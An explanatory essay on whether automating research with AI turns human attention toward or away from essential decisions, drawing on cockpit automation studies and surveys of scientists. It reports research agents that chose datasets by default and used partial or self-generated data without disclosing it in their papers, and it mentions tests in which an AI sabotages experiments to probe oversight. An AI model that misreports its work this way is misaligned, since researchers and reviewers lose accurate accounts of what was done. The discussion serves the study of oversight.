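# Does automating research with AI turn human attention towards the essential decisions or away from them?

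## The question, and what would count as an answer

Research automation means using machines to do scientific work that people would otherwise do, and it is older than present-day AI. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah recount in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) that by 2009 Ross King and colleagues had built a "Robot Scientist" that could identify genes involved in yeast metabolism on its own. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, have since extended automation to coding, analysis and writing papers. Most systems that automate a whole project work in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data.

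A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps, using tools such as code and search. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, distinguishes a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, from an agent, which takes on a whole task and opens files, runs commands and creates or changes documents to complete it. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to train a model three times on the same data and plot the errors. The agent writes the code, runs it, fixes what breaks and returns the plot with a summary. While it works, the researcher can redirect it by adding context, diagnosing a fault or changing the method, and each such input is an intervention. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research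 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Some of this labour goes into alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody can measure that property directly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that developers cannot safely put an advanced model where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore measure a proxy, something that stands in for the property, such as a score on an honesty test, and somebody has to judge how much the score reveals about the model. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, where competent experts may disagree about what counts as success. Writing the code for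 an experiment is crisp, but deciding what the experiment implies is fuzzy. Alignment research involves more fuzzy tasks than work on making models more capable, where benchmark scores give quick feedback. An automated alignment researcher is a research agent assigned to find methods that make AI models safer.

Both kinds of agent save people time. The dispute is over whether people then think more about the choices that matter most in a project, or hand those choices over with the rest of the work and no longer notice them.

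### Where the decisions are in a research project

An essential decision determines what a project can find or what its result means. These decisions are which question to ask, what to measure, how to design the study, how to interpret the result and whether to continue. Routine work is carrying out those decisions, for example by writing code, running experiments and formatting results.

A map of the whole process helps to show where each occurs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, offers one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which sorts more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The map is modelled on O\*NET, the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks.

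A small study can illustrate the phases. In a puzzle invented by Luo and colleagues, each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (for instance, exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol) determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new method learns such rules better than older methods do. There are twenty datasets of varying difficulty, but the researcher has time to use only four.

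| Phase | Essential decisions | Routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Whether rule learning deserves a study; whether to go on after a weak first result | Collecting earlier results; booking computer time |
| Design | Which four datasets; which measure of success; which older methods to compare | Writing out the plan; listing the settings to try |
| Build | Whether to use all the data or a sample; how to keep test items out of training | Writing the code that loads the data and trains the model |
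| Run | How many repetitions; when to abandon a run | Launching jobs; restarting those that crash |
| Analyse | Which runs count; whether a gain is more than noise; what it means | Computing averages; drawing plots |
| Communicate | What the paper claims; which departures from the plan it discloses | Formatting; references; status updates |

The choice of measure shows how much can hang on a small step. Luo and colleagues defined two measures for their puzzle and built them to be equally defensible. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more credit for rows with a greater variety of shapes:

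shape-weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢrᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i, and rᵢ is 1 if the program classifies the row correctly and 0 if it does not. Colour-weighted accuracy counts different colours instead of shapes. Luo and colleagues put wrong labels on 30% of the most colourful test rows, and one simple program scored 66.6% when weighted by shapes and 61.6% when weighted by colours. When they mislabelled rows with many shapes instead, it scored 68.0% by shapes and 71.5% by colours. The choice of measure, which may take up a single line of code, changed the same program's score by 5 points in the first test and 3.5 in the second.

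Essential decisions therefore occur in every phase, even those that look like pure execution. In a tally of agents' work by phase, like OpenAI's, the choice to train on a sample of the data would fall under code.

### Two claims about where attention goes

The claim that automation frees people for essential decisions rests on the bottleneck argument, which comes from labour economics. The economist David Autor argued in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), that when machines improve some steps of a process, the remaining human steps become more valuable because the process needs all of them. He drew on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which the failure of any one step ruins the product. In the model's simplest form, a project's chance of success is the chances of its steps multiplied together. In an invented example, execution succeeds half the time,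 so raising the chance of sound judgement from 60% to 70% adds five percentage points to the project's chance of success. If agents raise execution's success rate to 90%, the same improvement in judgement adds nine points.

Applied to research, the argument is that automation moves human attention towards the essential decisions. A project needs every phase, so as agents take over some tasks, the least automatable ones take a larger share of human effort. OpenAI expects these to become the important bottlenecks to progress. On this argument, they are also matters of judgement. Researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) rated engineering as easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

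This argument assumes that people spend the hours they save on judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists more time for oversight as a possible benefit of automating routine tasks, but adds that researchers could instead spend the time making models more capable. The argument also assumes that people will keep doing a task as long as they do it better than AI, and economists have recently given a reason to doubt that.

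Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. In their example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can fetch, analyse and draft in one unbroken chain, and a person then checks only the draft. If the person takes back the analysis because they would do it better, the data need a check before the analysis and the draft still needs one after it. Leaving the analysis with the AI saves the manual work and the extra check, but makes an error somewhere in the chain more likely. If the AI is reliable enough, the firm does better to leave the analysis with it, even though the person would do that step better. In data on business processes and occupations, Demirer and colleagues found that a step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do, as their model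 predicts.

That is one route to the opposing claim, that essential decisions become default decisions. A default decision is an essential one that takes effect without any person having weighed the alternatives. In the data scientist's chain, the choice of data and the method of analysis both take effect before anybody looks. In the model, checking the draft takes the same effort however many steps came before it. That is a large assumption for research, because the draft may not reveal what happened in those steps. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit AI-generated studies for methodological flaws. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time, about the same as chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

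Luo and colleagues also observed default decisions directly. They ran a system named Agent Laboratory a thousand times on the shape puzzle, telling it to choose four of the twenty datasets and shuffling the list each time. It made an explicit choice in 945 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. In other experiments, Agent Laboratory and a second system, The AI Scientist v2, sometimes used only part of the data or generated their own, and did not always disclose this in their papers. Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier. The datasets also had random letters for names, so the agent had little to choose by except the best scores of earlier methods. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current agents, but the runs do establish that a system can complete a study from start to finish while making one of its essential decisions by default.

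This can happen in many parts of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent probes another model to bring out bad behaviour. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results, even though the task appears well defined. These decisions affect whether the experiment is valid at all.

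People make default decisions too. A doctoral student may use the same benchmark as everyone else without weighing the choice. Supporting the second claim therefore requires evidence that default decisions are more common, or more consequential, in delegated work than they were when people did the work themselves.

### Four ways to make a decision

Much of the disagreement turns on what "making" a decision involves. Proposal means putting an option forward, and selection means making the final choice among options. In the puzzle study, the choice of datasets could go four ways:

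- A person proposes and selects. The researcher looks through the twenty datasets, draws up some candidate sets and picks one.
- AI proposes and a person selects. The agent offers three sets with reasons, and the researcher takes one or asks for more.
- AI selects and a person approves. The agent's plan names four datasets, and the researcher reads the plan and agrees to it.
- Nobody notices that there was a choice. The agent takes the top four while writing the loading code, and the paper gives results for "four datasets".

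Epoch AI rates how far AI has automated each research task on a scale from 0 to 5, and describes the ratings as quite subjective. Selection passes from the person to the AI between 3 and 4. At 3, AI does large parts of the task, but the person still makes the decisions. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves.

Approval is the hardest case to classify. The researcher may have weighed the agent's four datasets against others before agreeing, or may have let them through by default because the plan looked competent. Psychologists who study cockpits and control rooms describe two things that can go wrong here. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, usually when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias is relying on the system instead of one's own checking, either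 by following its recommendation or by missing a problem it did not flag. Even a person who selects carefully depends on the proposals, since the best set of datasets may not be among the three offered.

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies survey their staff about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run. Some of their proposed questions come close to the cases above, such as whether people chose from options that AI generated, or adopted its recommendations without significant modification. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate the AI's part. Surveys also cannot detect decisions that staff didn't notice. To find those, somebody has to read the logs and the code.

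### Attention per decision

A simple formula connects the two claims:

attention per decision = (hours − execution − checking) / number of decisions

"Hours" means the working week, "execution" means the time a person spends on routine work, and "checking" means the time spent verifying what agents or colleagues have produced. The time left after execution and checking is available for essential decisions.

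In an invented example, a researcher works 40 hours a week. Before automation, execution takes 30 hours and checking takes 4, which leaves 6 hours, or 15% of the week, for 6 essential decisions. Each decision gets 1 hour. After automation, execution falls to 6 hours and checking rises to 14, which leaves 20 hours, or 50% of the week, for decisions. But because agents finish projects faster, the researcher runs more of them and now faces 40 essential decisions, so each gets half an hour.

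Both claims can therefore be true at once. The researcher spends 20 hours a week on essential decisions instead of 6, as the bottleneck argument predicts, but each decision gets half as much thought as before. The time per decision falls if the number of decisions grows faster than the hours available for them. With 20 decisions a week instead of 40, each would still get an hour. There is reason to expect the number to grow, since OpenAI counted 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in August 2026.

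If the researcher cut checking from 14 hours to 4, attention per decision would rise to 45 minutes, but the increase might only reflect complacency. The formula also counts only the decisions that reach a person. With checking still at 14 hours, if the agents settled another 60 decisions without human attention, the average over all 100 would be 12 minutes. Hours of attention also differ in value. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors.

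### Measurements that would separate the claims

The share of the week that people spend on decisions cannot answer the question, because in the example that share more than triples while the attention per decision halves. Four other measurements would be more informative.

Time per decision is the most direct measure of attention. Chan and colleagues propose software that sorts researchers' on-screen activity into categories such as designing experiments, interpreting data and reviewing AI output. This would show how many hours go to each category, but someone would still have to count the decisions. It would also miss thinking done away from the screen and would not measure how hard people concentrate.

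Another measure is the number of options a person considered before choosing. Agents make alternatives easy to produce, so this number should hold steady or rise if the bottleneck argument is right, and fall towards one if people are approving options instead of selecting among them. The shuffled list that Luo and colleagues used on agents would also work on people. If reviewers' choices follow the order of presentation, they probably haven't compared the options.

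The rejection rate is the share of proposals that people turn down or substantially change. A rate near zero could mean that the proposals are excellent or that people aren't reading them. Planting some flawed proposals would distinguish between the two. Chan and colleagues describe a related test, in which an AI system follows instructions to sabotage experiments and the company records how often its oversight catches the attempt.

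None of this matters much unless people choose well, since a person can spend an hour, compare five options, reject four and still pick badly. Chan and colleagues would have companies record defects in AI-generated work according to how much human review each piece received. This is fairly straightforward for code, but experts may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and may find one only long after publication. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents, and teams of people and agents, on research problems whose solutions appeared after the agents' training data end, so that the right answer is known but the agents have not seen it. This method works less well for judging the safety of a new model, because there is no known answer to check against, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers could deploy a misaligned model before anybody catches the mistake.

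## Airline cockpits and control rooms: what people attend to when a machine does the routine work

Pilots and plant operators handed routine work to machines long before researchers could, so psychologists have had decades to study where pilots' and operators' attention went. Much of that research goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers who try to remove the human operator as unreliable still leave that person the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. The operators Bainbridge described mostly had to watch the automatic system and take over when something went wrong, whereas according to the bottleneck argument, people should end up with the work that needs their judgement.

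Taking over from a machine requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. An operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they acquire such knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would lack that experience. Airline pilots have since kept their hand-flying skills better than she feared. In a simulator, they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

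It is also hard to keep watching a display where little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not do this effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

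The problem is deeper when the computer makes decisions. The company installed it because it decides better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether its decisions are acceptable. When the two disagree, the operator has no good way to tell which is right. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. As a partial remedy, she proposed having the computer decide by methods and at a speed that people could follow, even where that was less efficient.

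Bainbridge cited evidence that automation can lead people to plan either less or more. In a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. This is probably because the autopilot was coping with the outside conditions, so pilots left that problem to it, whereas in the emergency it handled the routine flying and gave pilots time to think about the problem. If so, automation helps people think about a problem when it relieves them of other work.

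### What airline pilots think about

The most direct test of the freed-attention claim came three decades later, when Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, had 18 airline pilots fly an arrival into New York's JFK airport in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. They could choose between two levels of automation. At the higher level, the flight computer calculated when to start descending and managed the altitude and speed. At the lower level, the computer still steered the aircraft along the route, but the pilot estimated when to descend and dialled in each altitude and speed.

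Every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot to classify what they were thinking about at that moment as the task at hand, the wider flight (planning ahead, for example) or something unrelated, such as dinner. Each pilot answered eight times, for a total of 144 answers. The table groups the same answers in three ways: by level of automation, by whether the pilot was meeting the altitude and speed targets, and by whether either pilot in the cockpit was operating the automation's controls.

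| Situation | Answers | Task at hand | Wider flight | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting a target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not operating the controls | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

Pilots thought about the wider flight almost twice as often at the higher level of automation as at the lower one, and about unrelated things no more often. This is what the first claim predicts, but the evidence is thin because only 24 answers came from the lower level. Both levels were also fairly high, so the experiment cannot show what pilots think about when they fly by hand. And since the pilots chose the level themselves, something other than automation may explain the difference. Pilots tend to avoid the higher setting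 when they expect air traffic control to change its instructions or the wind to shift, and either would keep their minds on the immediate task at any level of automation.

The other rows are less encouraging. When pilots were meeting their targets, thoughts about the task were 24 percentage points less common than when they were missing them. Unrelated thoughts were 14 points more common. Thoughts about the wider flight were 10 points more common, but that difference was not statistically significant. When nobody was operating the controls, thoughts about the task were 23 points less common and unrelated thoughts 23 points more common, while planning was unchanged. Handing over a calculation may have freed the pilots to plan, but they did not plan more merely because they had nothing to do.

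Some of the planning was about the automation itself. The example Casner and Schooler gave the pilots of a thought about the wider flight was wondering what they might later need to enter into the flight computer. The researchers did not test whether the pilots understood their situation better at the higher level of automation, and in earlier experiments pilots using a lot of automation had failed basic questions about where they were. They expected minds to wander more on real long-haul flights, since the pilots in the study had a short, demanding task and knew that somebody was watching. Their explanation is partly that reliable automation, together with little guidance on how to monitor it, gives pilots few reasons to think beyond setting it up.

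Research on partly automated cars has not settled how automation affects drivers' attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies had conflicting results on drivers' mental workload and how often they looked away from the road.

### Why people stop checking

People can neglect a machine because they are busy, not only because they are bored. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation on a desktop computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant for one group, either high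 or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the other.

After about twenty minutes, people working with automation of constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people working with automation whose reliability varied. The constant reliability had made them check less carefully. When participants only had to monitor the automation, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability. That fits Bainbridge's half-hour limit, since each session lasted thirty minutes.

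The contrast suggests that complacency depends largely on how people divide their attention. Someone with three tasks looks at the ones that need it, and a task that has run smoothly on its own for twenty minutes seems to need it least. Thorough checking can also add to people's work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. Looking less often at a reliable system is therefore sensible up to a point.

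Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, extended this account to automation bias. They concluded from their review that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, and that both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A laboratory therefore cannot count on seniority, a warning in the manual or a second reviewer to prevent either problem.

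Psychologists call it an error of omission when someone misses a problem the machine didn't flag, and an error of commission when someone follows the machine's wrong advice despite contrary information. Suppose an agent trains a model on half of the data and doesn't mention this in its summary. A researcher who misses the problem because they never look at the data count makes an error of omission. If the agent reports that a new method works better, and the researcher agrees even though the plot shows that repeated runs differ by more than the supposed gain, the researcher makes an error of commission.

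Researchers have studied these errors closely in medicine, because computers there advise on decisions that doctors still make. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research on systems that support clinical decisions. Most studies found better overall performance with these systems, but Goddard and colleagues warned that people often fail to recognise the new errors the systems introduce. Average performance can improve even if doctors get some cases wrong that they would have got right on their own.

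Bad advice can strongly influence even very experienced radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got more than half of the badly advised cases wrong. The AI was simulated and the experimenters chose its errors, so the percentages do not carry over to hospitals.

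Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 paper, cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. Better models may not fix this. Accurate aids reduce errors overall but increase automation bias, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, so clinicians become less likely to catch the errors that remain. People who checked sources such as drug references more often made fewer errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. But participants in some experiments opened the information that showed the advice was wrong and still followed it.

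### When the machine chooses the action

Automation can enter a job at any of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. In a hospital, an automated system might draw attention to a symptom, offer a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers it. Human-factors researchers say a system has a higher degree of automation when it covers later stages or does more within a stage.

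In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to study the effects of increasing the degree of automation. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions in each by degree of automation and by result, then measured how closely the rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that results always rose with automation, and −1 means that they always fell. The score was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, and −0.34 for performance after it broke down completely and people had to do the task themselves again. Situation awareness, roughly a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, scored −0.29. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree stands, the farther it falls.

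The effect was strongest where automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that included this step, the score was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation and so cope better when the automation fails. Researchers take a similar step when they go from selecting among an agent's proposals to approving the agent's choice. If the finding holds for research, they should lose more understanding by handing over that choice than by delegating the coding or the data analysis.

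However, the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both used students. Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that students learning a laboratory task in a few hours are a poor guide to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and those four showed no consistent pattern. Air traffic controllers, for example, did no better or worse with more automation, before or after a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. More automation of the operating procedures made no difference to the operators' routine performance or workload, and it improved their situation awareness.

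Their early account of that experiment gives no result for operators taking back control after a breakdown, when the lumberjack effect should appear. Jamieson and Skraaning later tested the theory's predictions with expert operators in a nuclear simulator and reported no trade-offs (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the effect. The loss of awareness is therefore better established for novices than for professionals at their own work. Professionals can still follow bad advice, as the radiologists did, but that is a different failure from losing track of a plant.

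For research, following bad advice is probably the more important of the two. When an agent breaks down, the researcher at least knows that something is wrong. More often, the agent finishes the job and returns a plausible result with a mistake in it.

A common response is to add another aid that shows people where to look, but this carries a risk. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an experiment on simulated air traffic control in which participants had an advanced aid and a basic one that highlighted aircraft on a possible collision course. The results suggest that having both helps when the advanced aid fails and the highlighting still works. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at noticing the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to guide where they looked. A laboratory that uses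 one AI system to flag problems in another's work could face the same difficulty if both miss the same problem.

### From the control room to research

A pilot who misses an altitude can see the error on an instrument. In Casner and Schooler's simulator, pilots who had missed one kept their minds on the flight, with only 7% of their thoughts unrelated to it. Researchers get no such signal when a decision is made by default. When the research system Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on its list, it did not crash or show a warning. If researchers' minds wander while the work seems to be going well, as the pilots' did, they will wander during runs like these.

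Automation can conceal a fault. Bainbridge described control systems that compensate for a developing problem so well that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control, and she argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. Research agents can fail less obviously. For example, an agent that cannot load a large file might use a sample of it instead and produce a plot that looks much the same.

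The pilots also knew what counted as success. Air traffic control gave them a route, and a crossing counted as correct if it was within 300 feet and 10 knots of the assigned figures. When they thought about the wider flight, they were considering how to reach a goal that somebody else had set. Researchers have to choose the goal and decide how to recognise success. The experiment cannot show whether people with free attention would use it to question either of these choices. On fuzzy tasks, researchers are closer to Bainbridge's operator, who has to accept or reject a computer's decision without an independent standard to judge it by.

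Slow feedback makes complacency harder to correct. The participants whose automation kept changing stayed alert, presumably because they kept running into its failures. But a researcher may learn that an interpretation was wrong only years later, when somebody repeats the study, or never. In the meantime, it can be easy to assume that months of output are good even though nobody has examined them closely. The number of agents also matters. A researcher who watches one agent and does nothing else resembles the participants who only monitored, who did well. Someone who supervises eight agents while writing a paper is more like the participants who had to steer and manage fuel at the same time.

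Researchers have much more time than pilots. They can stop an agent, read its logs and repeat an experiment, and Bainbridge noted that people are impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. But researchers need some of that time to catch up on what the agent has been doing. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. If a researcher needed 20 minutes to get the same feel for each of eight agents' projects, catching up on all eight would take two hours and 40 minutes before the researcher made any decisions.

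## Scientists using AI assistants: where the saved hours go

In autumn 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a large study of how scientists use their AI assistants. The companies analysed records of what scientists did with the assistants and added surveys, whereas Casner and Schooler had asked pilots what was on their minds. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) covers Google's Gemini, *How scientists use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) covers Claude, and *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers OpenAI's ChatGPT.

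| Assistant | Records | Scientists surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | About 15 million interactions, from which software picked out the scientific work | More than 600 |
| Claude | 207,049 research sessions, August and September 2026 | 528 |
| ChatGPT | More than 580,000 research messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 |

Each sample leaves people out. Google had to infer which conversations were scientific, so it removed those that were educational or unrelated to work, kept those from the occupations that do most research, and then used an automatic classifier to identify the scientific ones. Anthropic counted only consumer plans. OpenAI studied academics on its free programme, to which scientists who avoid AI would not have applied. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that the programme had so many applicants that the company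 planned a lottery.

Software also did the labelling, and it makes mistakes. Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers. It identified the right scientific field in 83% of them and the right task in 69%, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. The errors matter less for broad categories such as data analysis, where the results hardly changed when Anthropic kept only the sessions its classifier was confident about. OpenAI's team saw the labels but not the messages, which protected scientists' privacy but meant nobody could check the labels by hand.

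### Seven hours a week

The scientists in Google's survey estimated that AI saved them just under seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. They put most of that time back into research. "Research" could mean rethinking a hypothesis or running three more experiments, so this finding is consistent with AI turning attention either towards the essential decisions or away from them.

In OpenAI's survey, respondents estimated that without AI, coding would take nearly three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The second estimate complicates the claim that automation frees people for essential decisions, because some of the saved hours would otherwise have gone into choosing and developing the question. This may be harmless if AI has only taken over the search for earlier work. But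 if scientists stop sooner because they already have a list of plausible ideas, they give each question less thought.

Nearly all respondents (98%) expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, and their most common reason was that they would finish research tasks faster. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that this was a forecast about an imagined discovery that would take ten years without AI. It does not show that discovery has already sped up.

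### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

Scientists in Google's survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up computational work, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation. That fits the bottleneck argument, but in a biology laboratory the bottleneck may be pipetting, which takes up a scientist's time and requires little judgement about what to study.

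A backlog does create one essential decision, which is what to test first. Suppose a laboratory can test two hypotheses a month. Its members used to come up with four and choose between them in a two-hour meeting, which allowed half an hour for each. With AI they come up with ten, so if the meeting still lasts two hours, each hypothesis gets 12 minutes. Giving each one half an hour again would take five hours, three more than before. Members who each save seven hours a week could easily find the extra time, but they might prefer to use it to run a third experiment.

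In Anthropic's economic scenarios, research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and would rise as much as 15 or 16 times if AI automated every step that is not physical. Anthropic says these scenarios depend on its assumptions and are not forecasts. The higher figure leaves little room for human judgement, because it assumes that AI would also choose the research questions.

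### What scientists hand over and what they keep

Anthropic compared how often researchers use Claude for each kind of task with how much of their research time that task normally takes. The time estimates come from SciNet, a dataset that divides scientific work into 7,262 tasks, much as O\*NET divides American jobs. The estimates exclude teaching and reviewing. The table gives the figures for four of the eight kinds of task, from Park and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

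| Kind of task | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The scientists in Anthropic's survey, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, ranked ideas and hypotheses as most important for research results, followed by gathering data. Researchers use Claude relatively little for the work they consider most important, which seems to support the first claim.

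The reasons scientists develop ideas themselves are less encouraging. Anthropic suggests that some prefer to do this work, but also that some think AI is not yet good at it. Tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's ratings of AI capability made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also emphasises that people use AI for what it does well. If scientists develop ideas themselves mainly because AI is worse at it, they may hand over more of this work as models improve. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a version of Claude for researchers, ideas and hypotheses already made up 8% of sessions.

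Data analysis, the work scientists delegate most, also involves essential decisions, such as which measure to use in the shape puzzle. A scientist who decides what question to study can therefore still hand over choices that determine the answer.

### Who comes up with the question

OpenAI's figures on ideas seem to differ from Anthropic's, largely because the two companies counted differently. *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI's summary of its study, reports that 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, explains that three messages about ideas were enough for a scientist to count towards the 68%. The scientists sent about 320 research messages each on average, so someone could qualify with about 1% of their messages. Anthropic counted sessions and gave each one a single task, so an idea that came up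 during data analysis might not be counted at all.

The messages about ideas divide as follows:

- In about 36%, the scientist had an idea and asked ChatGPT to refine it.
- In about 35%, the scientist supplied a specific question for ChatGPT to work on.
- In about 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose research questions.
- The remaining 6% fitted none of these descriptions.

Scientists therefore supplied the question or idea in about 71% of these messages. But Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions. When they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

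AI therefore influences research early, when scientists are deciding which possibilities to consider. But scientists already got ideas from supervisors, colleagues and papers before they had chatbots. AI's effect on their choices depends on how many of its proposals they adopt and what they would have studied otherwise. Liao told *Nature* that it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers.

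### How much time goes to checking

About 45% of the scientists OpenAI surveyed said the time they spent checking or correcting AI's answers limited its value. Google's respondents also reported spending substantial time verifying output. Some of the saved hours evidently go to checking, though neither finding shows how many.

Liao and colleagues used message records to count how often scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output, which is a rough measure of how often they question it. Scientists did so after about a third of requests on average. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. They may be reserving their scrutiny for the harder judgements, or ChatGPT may make more mistakes on those requests.

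The other two-thirds of requests are harder to interpret. One scientist may test a short program on known data and never mention the result to ChatGPT, while another may paste it into a project without reading it. Both would count as not following up. A follow-up may not be a check either, since people also ask for revisions when they change their minds.

More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study also used AI to assess other people's manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. Peer reviewers are among the people who are supposed to notice a bad choice of measure. If authors and reviewers both leave the analysis to AI, a choice the AI made by default could be published without anyone having considered it.

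Scientists might spend the saved hours on more projects, on checking, or on framing questions. The evidence is best for more projects. Scientists say they put most of the time back into research, and they have more hypotheses than they can test. There is also good evidence that checking takes some of the time. The evidence that they spend more time framing questions is weak, and their own estimates suggest that each idea takes them less time than it would without AI.

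### Why message counts cannot show who decided

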